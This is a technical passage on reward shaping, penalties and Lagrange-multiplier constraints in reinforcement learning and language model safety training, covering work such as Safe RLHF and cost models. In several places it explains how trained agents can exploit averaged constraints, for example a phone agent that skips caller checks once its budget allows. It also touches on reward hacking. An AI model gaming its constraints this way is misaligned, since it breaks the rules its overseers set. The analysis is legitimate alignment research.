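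The designers could try to encourage the check by assigning a potential of 5 to the state in which the agent has verified the caller and zero to every other state.

| | Verify first | Skip the check | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | −1 + 9 = 8 | 9 | Skip |
| Potential of 5 on the verified state | 4 + 4 = 8 | 9 | Skip |
| Penalty of 3 for skipping | −1 + 9 = 8 | 9 − 3 = 6 | Verify |
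| Potential of 5 that also remains at the end of a verified call | 4 + 9 = 13 | 9 | Verify |

With the potential, the agent receives 5 extra points when it verifies the caller and loses them again when it settles the dispute, so neither total changes. The penalty lowers only the total for skipping verification, which makes verifying the best choice once the penalty exceeds 1.

No choice of potentials can replace the penalty. Both routes lead from the same starting state to an end state with a potential of zero, so any potential adds the same amount to both. The penalty works because it adds different amounts. Like shaping, a penalty of 0.5 would leave skipping best, by 8.5 to 8, but only because skipping gains more than 0.5 in this task.

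The last row of the table shows how shaping becomes an incentive when designers forget the condition on end states. The leftover potential is a bonus of 5 for verifying, which ranks the two policies the same way as a penalty of 5 for skipping. A designer who wants the agent to verify callers might welcome this result, but it is no longer shaping in the strict sense.

### The loose meaning

A reinforcement learning algorithm usually receives a single number after each step. If that number is r − λc, where r is the reward for the step and c is its cost, the algorithm runs the same way whether its designers call λc a penalty or a shaping term.

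Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, use this formula to limit the force that simulated robots apply to their joints. When they fix λ in advance, they call the method reward shaping. *MC-CPO* (2026) uses the phrase in the same way for a tutoring system whose reward is engagement minus two learning-related penalties with fixed weights. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), a survey of training methods for language models, applies the term reward shaping to any auxiliary terms added to the main reward.

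These penalties do not telescope, so a robot that strains its motors at every step loses points at every step and never gets them back. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the best policy stays the same, and Tessler and colleagues want it to change.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) uses the term more carefully. It studies reward functions written by language models, including some with penalties for getting stuck, and states that these functions are not guaranteed to preserve the best policy. Even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone may change which behaviour scores best. A bonus at every step is riskier because it can reward the agent for dragging out the task.

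Mixing up the two meanings can lead to wrong conclusions about penalties. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, argues that "reward shaping" cannot enforce a hard constraint. In its example, a risky action breaks a rule with a small probability ε, and each violation subtracts M points. If the risky action scores G points more than the safe one before the penalty, it still scores higher on average when G > εM. *SARC* concludes that for any finite M, the penalty gives the wrong policy when ε is small enough.

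This is correct, but only because the argument fixes M first and then picks ε. For any given G and ε, a penalty above G/ε is enough. With G = 1 and ε = 0.001, for example, M has to exceed 1,000. So the example shows that the right penalty size depends on the task and can be large, as it did for self-driving cars. *SARC*'s stronger argument is the familiar one that very large penalties cause numerical problems in training.

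Strict shaping fails at this job no matter how large the potential is. Even with a potential of five million on the verified state, the phone agent's totals would still be 8 and 9.

### Reward shaping as a game

Language model researchers use "reward shaping" still more broadly, for any transformation of a reward model's score. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, treat the choice of transformation as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower then makes its best response. The leader, who supplies the reward model, knows how much the user values each answer but may give the language model different rewards. The language model is the follower, and it maximises expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from a base model.

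For any reward r, the follower's best response is to give each answer y a probability proportional to

(probability of y under the base model) × exp(r(y)/β)

Suppose the base model gives a left-leaning answer to a political question 90% of the time and a neutral one 10%. The user values these answers at 1 and 2, and β is 1. If the leader uses these values as rewards, the neutral answer's probability rises only to 0.23, and the user's average value is 1.23. With rewards of 0 and 3 instead, the probability rises to 0.69, and the average value is 1.69.

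The policy in this formula depends only on the gap between the two rewards. Subtracting a penalty of 2 from the left-leaning answer's reward would leave rewards of −1 and 2, which have the same gap as 0 and 3 and therefore give the same policy. So what Wang and colleagues call reward shaping is equivalent here to a penalty on the answer the user likes less. The shaping is meant to offset another penalty, the KL term, which keeps the model close to a biased starting point.

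Strict shaping could not achieve this. When a model receives one score for a complete answer, the answer is an end state and has a potential of zero. The shaping term is then −Φ(prompt), which is the same for every answer and cancels out of the probabilities.

The leader could raise the neutral answer's probability further by choosing larger rewards, but this would move the model further from the base model and make reward hacking more likely. Wang and colleagues therefore require all rewards to lie between 0 and a bound B. They prove that the leader should then give B to every answer whose value to the user is above a threshold and 0 to every answer below it. The threshold is the average value that the user gets from the resulting policy. In the political example with B = 3, it is 1.69, which lies between the values of the two answers.

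In practice, they estimate a threshold for each prompt from ten sampled answers and replace the sharp step with a smooth curve. They tested the method on two models of 8 billion parameters, using the shaped rewards to steer word choice as the models wrote. In all six comparisons they report, average reward was 0.10 to 0.32 points higher than with the same steering methods without shaping. GPT-4 judged the answers at least as good as the unshaped ones about two-thirds of the time. That figure includes ties, so the improvement may be fairly modest.

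### Best policies and trained policies

The shaping theorem describes the best policy, but a training run of limited length may never reach it. Hounwanou and colleagues distinguish which policy is best from how fast an agent learns, and claim to answer only the first question.

Many reinforcement learning algorithms estimate the long-run reward for each action in each state. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that shaping leads to the same updates as starting these estimates at the potentials and training on the original reward. A potential therefore acts as an initial estimate of how good a state is. Enough experience will correct this estimate, but training can stop before that happens.

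For example, suppose the designers raise the potential on the phone agent's verified state from 5 to 20. Verifying the caller then gives an immediate reward of 19, and settling the dispute afterwards gives a reward of −11. If all estimates start at zero, the agent's first estimate for verifying can be as high as 19, compared with 9 for skipping. The estimate for verifying falls to 8 only after the agent has learned about the negative reward in the next step. If the designers stopped training before then, they might find an agent that verifies every caller and conclude that shaping had made it compliant. With more training, the agent would go back to skipping the check.

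The effect on learning speed can be large. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) trained an agent to cross a grid, with potentials that rose steadily towards the goal. They then added the same constant to the potential of every state except the end states. This leaves the best policy unchanged, but with a discount factor of 0.95 it shifts the reward for every step before the last.

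When the only reward was 1 point for reaching the goal, just one of the tested constants for each set of initial estimates let the agent find the best route within 250,000 steps. The constant also mattered when neural networks were used to balance a pole on a moving cart, where every positive shift tested left performance close to zero.

Language models are even further from the theorem's setting, because their training starts from a policy with strong tendencies and stops long before the policy is optimal. A shaping term can therefore change how a trained model behaves even though it doesn't change the best policy. A penalty can also change the best policy without training the model to follow it. Li and Shi's document-editing agent never tried asking for permission, so penalties alone did not teach it to ask, even though asking was part of the best policy.

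### Differences that remain

Although the loose usage blurs the terms, four practical differences remain.

| Added term | Changes the best policy? | Refers to a stated budget? | Coefficient adapts during training? | Acts at run time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | No | No | The potentials can change | No |
| Fixed linear penalty | Yes, if large enough | No | No | No |
| Rectified penalty | Yes, if large enough | Yes | In some methods | No |
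| Penalty with an adjusted Lagrange multiplier | Yes, if the constraint matters | Yes | Yes | No |
| Threshold reward used while a model writes | Yes | No | No, but the threshold depends on the prompt | Yes |

How designers should judge the result also depends on whether the best policy changes. In the classical setting that Bahrpeyma describes, the agent trains on the shaped reward, but its designers evaluate it on the original reward alone. By that standard, a phone agent that verifies callers and earns 8 instead of 9 has failed. A penalty, however, is meant to make the agent accept the lower reward in order to verify callers. If the designers later phase the penalty out, the best policy is again to skip the check.

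A fixed penalty can change which policy is best without ensuring that the robot meets the requirement. Tessler and colleagues wanted six simulated robots to keep their average torque below 25%, but the formula r − λc doesn't include that limit. With λ = 0.1, four robots met the limit and two did not. HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, met it with only 14% torque, but its reward fell from about 2,990 to slightly below zero. Even with λ = 100, the humanoid robot used 30.5% torque and earned much less reward, so training had probably failed to find a good policy. When the method adjusted λ during training, all six robots ended below the limit or less than two percentage points above it.

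However, adaptation alone does not turn shaping into a penalty. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that potentials can change during training without affecting the best policy, as long as each step subtracts the old state's potential as it was when the agent left and adds the new state's potential as it is when the agent arrives. Bahrpeyma warns that this can fail when an algorithm stores and reuses old experiences. If it updates only one of the two potentials, they no longer cancel.

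Most of these terms apply only during training. The robots' controllers do not subtract λc while the robots walk, so any restraint in their movement comes from how training changed their policies. The threshold reward of Wang and colleagues is an exception, because it changes the probability of each word as the model generates text and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

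## Penalties, constraints and Lagrange multipliers

In the torque experiment, all six robots ended below or close to their limit when training adjusted λ. With this method, designers specify a limit rather than the penalty for a violation, and the training procedure searches for the coefficient that meets that limit.

### The constrained problem and its Lagrangian

A constrained Markov decision process is a sequential task with limits on cost. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, define it by its parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, a probability for each starting state, a reward for each step, and one or more costs for each step, each with its own limit. J_R(π) and J_C(π) are the expected totals of reward and cost over an episode, usually with a discount on later steps. With one cost,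 the problem is

maximise J_R(π) over all policies π with J_C(π) ≤ d

A language model answering a single prompt fits this definition as a one-step episode, where the prompt is the state and the whole answer is the action.

Discounting is natural for rewards, but when it is applied to constraint costs, a policy can stay within its budget by breaking the rule late. With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation at step 100 counts for only about 37% as much as one at the start.

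For a small task with known probabilities, linear programming finds the best compliant policy exactly. For neural networks, designers usually work with the Lagrangian,

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ·(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

Suppose one person picks a policy and an opponent then picks λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy is over budget, the opponent can push L down without limit by raising λ. If it is under budget, the opponent does best with λ = 0, so L equals J_R(π). The policy that scores highest against this opponent is therefore the compliant policy with the highest J_R.

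Training algorithms reverse the order and look for the λ that minimizes the highest score any policy can reach. This problem is convex in λ, however complicated the policy is. The minimum is never below J*, the reward of the best compliant policy, and equals J* when strong duality holds.

In that case the solution also satisfies

λ*·(J_C(π*) − d) = 0

which mathematicians call complementary slackness. Either the best policy uses its whole budget or the multiplier is zero. The phone agent gains 0.2 in reward for each check it skips, so it uses its full 5% allowance and the multiplier is 0.2. If skipping gained nothing, the multiplier would be zero.

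The multiplier also measures how much the agent's expected reward would rise per unit of extra allowance. If the bank raised the allowance from 5% to 6%, expected reward would rise by 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accordingly describes the multiplier as a learned price of constraint violation.

### How training adjusts the multiplier

The standard rule for updating the multiplier is

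λ ← max(0, λ + η·(J_C(π) − d))

where η is a step size. When the policy is over budget, λ rises and the next policy has more reason to comply. When the policy has budget to spare, λ falls and reward counts for more.

Suppose the phone agent starts with λ = 0 and η = 0.12, and training finds the best policy for the current λ in every round. This gives the following sequence.

| Round | λ | Checks skipped | Change in λ per round |
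|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | All | +0.114 |
| 2 | 0.114 | All | +0.114 |
| 3 to 7 | 0.228, falling to 0.204 | None | −0.006 |
| 8 | 0.198 | All | +0.114 |
| 9 to 27 | 0.312, falling to 0.204 | None | −0.006 |
| 28 | 0.198 | All | +0.114 |

From round 8 on, the pattern repeats every 20 rounds. The agent skips every check in one round and none in the other 19, so over a full cycle it skips exactly 5% of checks. The multiplier oscillates around 0.2, its correct value. But no single round has a policy that skips 5% of checks, so whoever stops training has to deploy a policy that skips either all of them or none.

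Within each round, the policy trains on an ordinary linear penalty, so the method resembles a penalty with a learned coefficient. But the procedure now includes the budget d, which designers can choose in units they understand, such as the share of calls without a check. They don't have to guess how many settled disputes one skipped check is worth.

### The case against fixed weights

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that designers with a non-negotiable requirement should solve the constrained problem instead of subtracting a fixed multiple of the cost. They note that a fixed penalty is the multiplier method with a step size of zero.

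One problem is that the right coefficient may not exist. Their example minimises cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, for x between 0 and π/2, where the budget ε is between 0 and 1. As x grows, cos x falls and sin x rises, so the best x uses the whole budget. With ε = 0.5, the solution is x = π/6, where cos x is about 0.87.

A fixed penalty changes the task to minimising

cos x + λ·sin x = √(1 + λ²)·cos(x − arctan λ)

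The function curves downwards on this interval, so its lowest point is at one of the ends. It equals 1 at x = 0 and λ at x = π/2. If λ is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where the cost is 1, or twice the budget. If λ is above 1, the minimum is at 0, which leaves the whole budget unused. At λ = 1 the two ends tie, so no value of λ puts the minimum at π/6.

Setting λ to the Lagrange multiplier does not help. For ε = 0.5 the multiplier is ε/√(1 − ε²), or about 0.58. With that weight the function is highest at π/6, so the correct answer is the worst point of the penalised problem. The moderate policy in the three-policy example could not be reached for the same reason.

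Ramirez and colleagues exempt classical penalties, which penalize only the violation, not the whole cost. A rectified penalty solves the example once ρ exceeds about 1.73, although gradient descent that starts too close to π/2 still ends up there.

Multipliers don't solve this automatically either. At the right λ, the solution is a peak of the Lagrangian, so gradient descent on x moves away from it and plain alternating updates fail. Ramirez and colleagues recover the solution at every budget they tested by making λ respond to the current violation as well as the accumulated ones. This acts much like adding a quadratic penalty, κ/2·(sin x − ε)², to the Lagrangian. With ε = 0.5, this term turns the peak into a valley when κ exceeds about 1.54. The successful method therefore combines a multiplier with something close to a penalty on violations, as Belouadah and colleagues also do in *CSPO*.

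Their second reason is that tuning takes effort. In one test, at least half of a neural network's weights had to be zero. The search for a suitable coefficient began with two values that left 25% and 85% of the weights in use, and took five more to come within a percentage point of 50%. The search required seven full training runs, while a method with a multiplier can reach the target in one.

In another test, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of the fixed coefficients tested came within a percentage point of the target. The multiplier method came that close with step sizes that spanned orders of magnitude. It added about 5% to the training time in this test and less than 2% in the sparsity test.

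Someone still has to choose the step size, and a poor choice makes the search for the right target slow or unstable. Unlike a poor coefficient, though, a poor step size doesn't change the target.

The last reason is accountability. Other people can check a stated limit, and relaxing it is a visible decision. Lowering a coefficient also relaxes the requirement, but it looks like routine tuning. A language model that should never give unsafe answers may then give a few in exchange for slightly more helpfulness, without anyone having agreed to this. Of the four penalties compared earlier, this criticism applies mainly to the linear one, because the other three also refer to a budget.

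Ramirez and colleagues do not recommend constraints for everything. They consider a penalty more natural when designers only want less of something and have no clear threshold in mind. They also accept that constrained problems can be harder to solve, and that a model that meets a constraint on its training data may break it on new data.

### Mixing a cautious and a reckless policy

The cosine example depends on having to choose a single x. If the budget applied to an average, one could pick 0 half the time and π/2 the other half. Sin x would then average 0.5, exactly the budget, and cos x would also average 0.5, compared with 0.87 for the best single choice.

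The same is true of the three policies. Suppose a system follows the cautious policy (reward 4, violation rate 0) on a random half of its calls and the reckless policy (reward 10, violation rate 0.10) on the rest. Its expected reward is 7 and its expected violation rate is 0.05. The moderate policy has the same violation rate but a reward of only 6, so the mixture solves the constrained problem better. However, half of the system's calls then follow the reckless policy, which breaks the rule at twice the permitted rate.

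This may not be what the designers had in mind, but it meets the requirement as they wrote it, because J_C(π) ≤ d limits only an average. How often the system makes the random choice also matters. If it chooses separately for each call, the violation rate over many calls will be close to 5%. If it chooses once, when the bank installs it, the expected rate is the same, but there is a 50% chance that every customer gets the reckless policy.

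Randomising removes the non-convex regions of the trade-off between reward and constraint, where fixed penalty weights fail. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that strong duality holds for a general class of policies, and approximately for neural networks that can represent a rich enough range of policies.

Chen, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *ConstrainedSQL*, derive a version for language models. They consider training with a KL penalty, whose coefficient is β, and rewards and constraints no larger than B. If the network can match any policy to within an error ν, the gap between the two sides of the duality is at most

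(β + B + B·Λ)·ν

where Λ is the sum of the multipliers in a slightly modified version of the problem. Nobody knows ν for a real language model, so the formula explains where the gap comes from more than it measures it.

Strong duality can also fail when designers are unsure about the environment. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small example where a transition probability is only known to lie within a range, and the policy has to perform well in the worst case. The duality gap in this example is positive, but it disappears when the range shrinks to a single value.

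### A task that no fixed weights can specify

Even with strong duality, knowing the right multiplier may not reveal the right policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows this with an agent that has to monitor two regions, R₁ and R₂. From a base, R₀, it must move to one of the regions at the next step. From a region, it can stay or return to the base. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region, and otherwise as much time as possible at the base.

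The solution is for the agent to choose each of its two options with probability one half at every step, so that it spends exactly a third of its time in each place.

If fixed weights replace the requirements, the agent earns 1 for each step at the base, λ₁ for each step in R₁ and λ₂ for each step in R₂.

- If both weights are below 1, the best policy returns to the base at every second step. That leaves half of the time for the two regions together, and they need two-thirds.
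- If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the best policy stays in that region forever.
- If both weights equal 1, every step earns the same and every policy is optimal, including one that never visits R₂.

The correct multipliers are the pair (1, 1). They make the coin-tossing policy optimal, but only in the sense that they make everything optimal.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect such ties to be widespread. An unconstrained problem always has an optimal deterministic policy, but a constrained problem often needs a random one. Optimizing the Lagrangian at the correct multiplier is an unconstrained problem, so a deterministic policy must tie with the random one the designers want. In the three-policy example, the cautious and reckless policies tie at λ = 60, as do all mixtures of them, so the designers can't tell from the tie that the right mixture is half and half.

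The proposed remedy is to keep updating the multipliers during use. In training, the agent learns a policy that takes the multipliers as an extra input, and it practises with many different values. During use, a region's multiplier rises while the agent neglects that region and falls while the agent visits it more than required. The multiplier therefore tracks how much of the required time the agent has yet to spend there. When the multiplier for R₁ is large enough, the agent goes to R₁ and stays until the multiplier has fallen again.

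They prove that this behaviour meets every requirement in the long run with probability one. Its expected long-run reward is at most η·B²/2 below the best, where B bounds the difference between any single reward and the required level. The proof assumes that some policy meets all requirements by some margin and that the agent's measurements are unbiased. In a simulation where the agent had to spend 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, all 100 runs met all four requirements over 200,000 steps.

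The guarantee covers the agent's history as a whole, so no single policy along the way has to be compliant. This seems fine for a patrol robot. But a phone agent built this way would keep count of its skipped checks and, after enough compliant calls, start skipping them again because the budget allows it. The designers would also need a reliable measure of violations in live calls.

An alternative is to pick at random among all the policies that appeared during training, since their average does solve the problem. With neural networks, this would require storing the weights from every round, which Calvo-Fullana and colleagues consider impractical.

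### Early results with simulated robots

Well before anyone applied these methods to chatbots, Achiam and colleagues used simulated robots to compare fixed penalties with constraints. In one task, a four-legged robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a safe area narrower than the circle. They tried penalty coefficients of 1, 5 and 50. With a coefficient of 1, the robot earned reward but violated the constraint by a wide margin. With a coefficient of 5, it kept violations low but never learned to earn any reward. A useful coefficient, if one existed, therefore lay between 1 and 5.

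They also tested a learned multiplier, which usually led to a compliant policy in the end, but costs went well above and below the limit during training. The four-legged robot stayed roughly within its limit until about round 350, when it learned to run. Its costs then rose sharply, because a robot that can run gains more by leaving the safe area, and the multiplier was still suited to a robot that couldn't run. With a simpler robot, a high starting value of 1,000 secured compliance but could reduce the reward substantially.

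The example also applies to systems other than robots. The right multiplier depends on what a system can do, so it can change quickly when the system learns a new skill.

Constrained Policy Optimization calculates a new multiplier at every update instead of adjusting the old one. It approximates the reward and the cost near the current policy, then finds the best step that meets the cost limit without moving the policy more than a set amount. If no such step exists, it takes a step aimed only at reducing the cost. Costs stayed close to the cost limit in all the paper's experiments.

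Achiam and colleagues also derive a worst-case bound on how far one update can take the policy over budget. The bound contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 for a discount factor of 0.99, so it is much weaker than the experimental results. The experiments used small networks, with two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units.

### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, applied the Lagrange multiplier to language models. As far as they know, they were the first to combine constrained reinforcement learning with human feedback. They observed that a single preference score mixes helpfulness with harmlessness. A detailed answer to "how to become a serial killer" is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful, so a person choosing between the two has to weigh helpfulness against harm.

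Crowdworkers therefore judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately. They first marked each answer as safe or unsafe, checking it against 14 categories of harm. They then ranked answers to the same prompt once for each quality. They agreed with each other in 69% of helpfulness judgements and 67% of safety judgements, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

A reward model was trained on the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. The cost model gives unsafe answers a positive score and safe ones a negative score.

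Dai and colleagues first require every answer to every prompt to have a cost of at most zero. Because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, they replace it with a limit on the average cost. This requirement is weaker because costs can be negative, so very safe answers can make up for a very harmful one. For example, nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 9 have an average cost of zero. Lowering the limit makes harmful answers less likely but does not cap their share.

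Training alternates between the language model and the multiplier. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), an extension to models that also accept images, describes a similar procedure in detail. It estimates J_C from a moving average of recent costs and divides the whole objective by 1 + λ, so that a large multiplier does not lead to very large updates. It also adjusts the logarithm of λ, which keeps λ positive:

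ln λ ← ln λ + α·λ·J_C

Here α is a step size, and J_C is the average cost relative to the limit. Under this formula, λ changes by roughly α·λ²·J_C per step, so a multiplier that has fallen to 0.1 changes about 100 times more slowly than one at 1. If a model becomes harmful again after a long compliant phase, the correction may come late.

Dai and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, in three rounds. On their test prompts, the share of answers that crowdworkers marked as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also found the final model much more helpful than the original.

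The multiplier was only partly responsible for this result, because each round also used new human judgements and newly trained reward and cost models. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the model and added the successful prompts to the training data.

Dai and colleagues also tested the multiplier more directly, by training models with seven different fixed weights on the cost: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this "reward shaping", in the loose sense of the term, and they used GPT-4 to judge the models. Weights of 0.5 and below put too little emphasis on safety, and weights of 5 and above put too little on helpfulness. The models with weights of 1 and 2 improved on both counts, but by less than the model with the learned multiplier.

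In theory, a fixed weight should have been able to match the multiplier, because Safe RLHF includes a KL penalty, which gives every λ exactly one best policy and so removes the ties that cause trouble in the monitoring problem. If training reached the best policy, a fixed weight equal to λ* would produce the same model as the adjusted multiplier. The multiplier's advantage must therefore come from the path that training took, or from a gap between the fixed weights tested. For language models, the cosine example is a weaker argument for multipliers than the fact that they help to find a good weight.

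*ConstrainedSQL* shows this practical advantage. Chen and colleagues trained models to turn questions into database queries, using five constraints and a reward for correct results. For example, at least 95% of answers had to be in the right format, and at least 95% of queries had to run. With fixed weights, the researchers would have had to choose five coefficients at once.

Chen and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model beat an earlier method with hand-designed rewards on all three benchmarks, scoring 82.0% to 79.3% on one of them. At 7 billion parameters the results were mixed. On the hardest benchmark their model scored 61.9%, while the earlier method scored 60.9% when they reran it and 63.1% in its original publication.

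A multiplier works only if every part of training takes the constraint into account. In *Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Hu, Pei and colleagues (2023) added a multiplier to a method that also breeds a population of policies and keeps the most successful. Selecting policies by reward alone filled the training data with experience from policies that ignored the constraint, so they had to rank the population by both reward and constraint violations.

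### Oscillation and the last policy

Defenders of fixed penalties can reply that multipliers make training less stable, and that the theory often covers only an average over the whole run. Both points are correct for the standard method. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, explain that Safe RLHF has no guarantee for the final model, which is the one people use.

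The cause is a kind of rotation. Let x be how far the policy is from its solution and y how far the multiplier is from its own. In the simplest case, each update adds α·y to x and subtracts α·x from y, where α is the step size. By Pythagoras' theorem, each update multiplies the distance of (x, y) from the solution by √(1 + α²). The policy and multiplier therefore circle the solution while moving further from it, with the distance growing by about 17% per update if α = 0.6.

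Li and colleagues also give a small example that resembles RLHF. A model has two possible answers to one prompt. Answer A earns a reward of 1 and answer B earns nothing, but the model may give answer A at most 30% of the time. The reference model already gives answer A 30% of the time, and the coefficient of the KL penalty is β = 0.05. The best policy is to stay at 30%, but with step sizes of 0.6, the standard updates keep oscillating and never settle there.

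If every use of answer A counts as a cost of 1, a fixed penalty of exactly λ = 1 solves this problem. It cancels the reward for answer A, and the KL penalty then keeps the model at the reference. But the best policy is very sensitive to λ. According to the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, the model gives answer A 76% of the time if λ is 0.9 and about 5% of the time if λ is 1.1. A designer is therefore unlikely to guess the right coefficient, and a multiplier that fluctuates between 0.9 and 1.1 moves the best policy between these two rates.

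As a remedy, Li and colleagues propose an optimistic update, meant to anticipate the next violation. If g_t is the current excess cost and g_{t−1} the previous one, the multiplier moves in proportion to 2g_t − g_{t−1} instead of g_t. When the excess is shrinking, this step is smaller than the usual one, so the multiplier slows down before it overshoots. These steps add up to the sum of all past violations plus one extra copy of the latest. Ramirez and colleagues needed the same kind of correction for the cosine example.

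Li and colleagues prove that the final policy and multiplier approach the solution at a geometric rate in the full version, which also anticipates changes in the policy. They assume that training can choose any policy, that some policy satisfies the constraints by some margin, and that the reference model gives every answer at least some minimum probability.

The theorem for neural networks is weaker and guarantees only that the final policy ends up within some distance of the solution. That distance depends on training errors and on the minimum probability, which is extremely small for long answers, so the theorem may not be very informative about how close a real language model gets.

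They tested the method on the same Alpaca model, with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. The optimistic version met the safety constraint and kept a competitive reward, while the standard version ended up less safe. However, they deliberately chose step sizes large enough to destabilise the standard method. The test shows that optimistic updates tolerate such settings better, but not how much they help when the step sizes are moderate. The same reward and cost models guided the training and scored the final answers.

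Other researchers have addressed the oscillation in related ways. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes controllers borrowed from engineering that adjust the multiplier based on the violation's current size and trend as well as its running total. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) uses the same quadratic term that fixed the cosine example to seek a guarantee for the final policy.

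A stable final policy still meets the requirement only on average. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF also gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet even the average limit.

Multipliers also depend heavily on how cost is measured. If the cost model rates a harmful kind of answer as safe, the measured cost goes down, the multiplier falls, and training puts more weight on helpfulness. A fixed coefficient would not fall. In Safe RLHF, the cost model correctly classified answers as safe or unsafe in 96% of test cases in the first round, but in only about 85% in the second and third.

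## How violations are detected and scored

Unlike a multiplier, a fixed penalty doesn't weaken when a cost model makes mistakes, but it still misses undetected violations and penalises harmless behaviour that a detector mistakes for a violation. Designers usually detect violations with a learned cost model, written rules, or audits of some of the system's answers.

### Cost models trained on comparisons

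A cost model can learn from comparisons as a reward model does, except that people mark which of two answers is more harmful. The zero point of its scores is then just as arbitrary, so comparisons alone don't determine which scores count as harmful, and a budget on those scores has no clear meaning. Comparisons also rank answers that are both harmless. Suppose two answers explain how to sharpen a kitchen knife, and only one includes a safety warning. People may mark the other as more harmful, and training then raises its cost score even though it is harmless.

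In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues dealt with this by adding safety labels. For a pair in which people judged A more harmful than B, their training minimises

−log σ(C(A) − C(B)) − log σ(s_A·C(A)) − log σ(s_B·C(B))

where C is the cost score, σ is the same function as in the reward model's formula, and s is +1 for an answer that people labelled harmful and −1 for one they labelled harmless. The comparison term widens the gap between the two answers, while the label terms push harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below it.

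Pandit and colleagues argue that the comparisons can still overwhelm the labels. In their example, a very safe answer has a fixed score of −0.9. Another answer is slightly less safe but also has a harmless label, and its score C is unknown. K answers to one prompt form K(K − 1)/2 pairs but have only K labels, so the example counts the comparison K(K − 1)/2 times and the label K times. The loss is then lowest where

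σ(C) = (K − 1)/2 · σ(−0.9 − C)

With K = 5, C is about 0.1, so the cost model classifies a harmless answer as harmful. The score rises further with more answers.

The loss that Dai and colleagues describe differs slightly from this one. It includes both labels with every comparison, so the label counts as often as the comparison does. The factor (K − 1)/2 then becomes 1, and the solution is C = −0.45, which is on the harmless side no matter how many comparisons there are. The example also holds the very safe answer's score at −0.9, although training could satisfy the ranking by lowering that score instead. The example shows what can happen when comparisons outnumber labels, but it doesn't show that Safe RLHF has this flaw.

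### Absolute labels

Pandit and colleagues propose dropping the comparisons. Instead, people label each answer as safe or unsafe, and a classifier learns to predict the label. Its estimated probability that an answer is unsafe serves as the cost. To build the classifier, they started from the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, an open model, and trained it on 2,500 prompts with answers. They deliberately included safe answers that contain alarming words, such as lessons on ethical hacking.

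In one test prompt, a novelist asked how a character could pick a lock. The answer said this was impossible without a lockpick and suggested calling a locksmith. Safe RLHF's cost model scored the answer as harmful, while the new cost model gave it a cost close to zero.

Absolute labels still depend on the standard used to assign them. Here, an answer is unsafe if it contains anything that could help someone do harm, whatever the user's purpose. Another prompt asked how citizens in a dystopian story could smuggle information past surveillance, and the answer suggested codes and encrypted networks. The human label was "unsafe", and the new cost model also classified the answer as unsafe, with a score of 0.994. A penalty based on this signal would discourage a fair amount of ordinary fiction.

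To compare the two cost models, Pandit and colleagues generated answers to 1,000 prompts with each of the two trained language models. Both cost models scored all the answers, and people then checked them.

| Answers from | Cost model | Answers passed as safe | People agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 94 | 86 |
| Safe RLHF | New | 786 | 714 |
| New method | Safe RLHF | 230 | 217 |
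| New method | New | 898 | 842 |

When either cost model passed an answer, people agreed that it was safe more than 90% of the time. The cost models differed in how many safe answers they rejected. People judged at least 714 of Safe RLHF's answers safe, but its own cost model passed only 86 of those, so it wrongly rejected at least 628.

Pandit and colleagues tested Safe RLHF's cost model on 1,000 examples from the Safe RLHF test data. It flagged all 534 unsafe answers but also 422 of the 466 safe ones, for an accuracy of 58%. This is hard to reconcile with the 85% to 96% that Dai and colleagues report. Either a misplaced zero point or a difference in how the two groups ran the model would produce this pattern.

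They also retrained their own cost model on the Safe RLHF training data, and it classified 97% of the same examples correctly. This is a fairer comparison, but it doesn't isolate the effect of absolute labels, because the new model started from a chat model that already had safety training, whereas Safe RLHF's started from a plain language model.

Dai and colleagues, however, found that using a safety classifier's raw scores as the cost reduced harm much less than their combination of comparisons and labels. They argue that comparisons give training a direction, while labels are needed to adjust the balance between helpfulness and safety. A classifier can give a terrible answer and a mildly bad one nearly the same cost if both are clearly unsafe, so the policy gains little by replacing the first with the second. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that their method does not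 distinguish degrees of harm. A good cost model probably needs both comparisons and labels, but neither paper's tests settle the disagreement.

### Separating the cost model from the penalty

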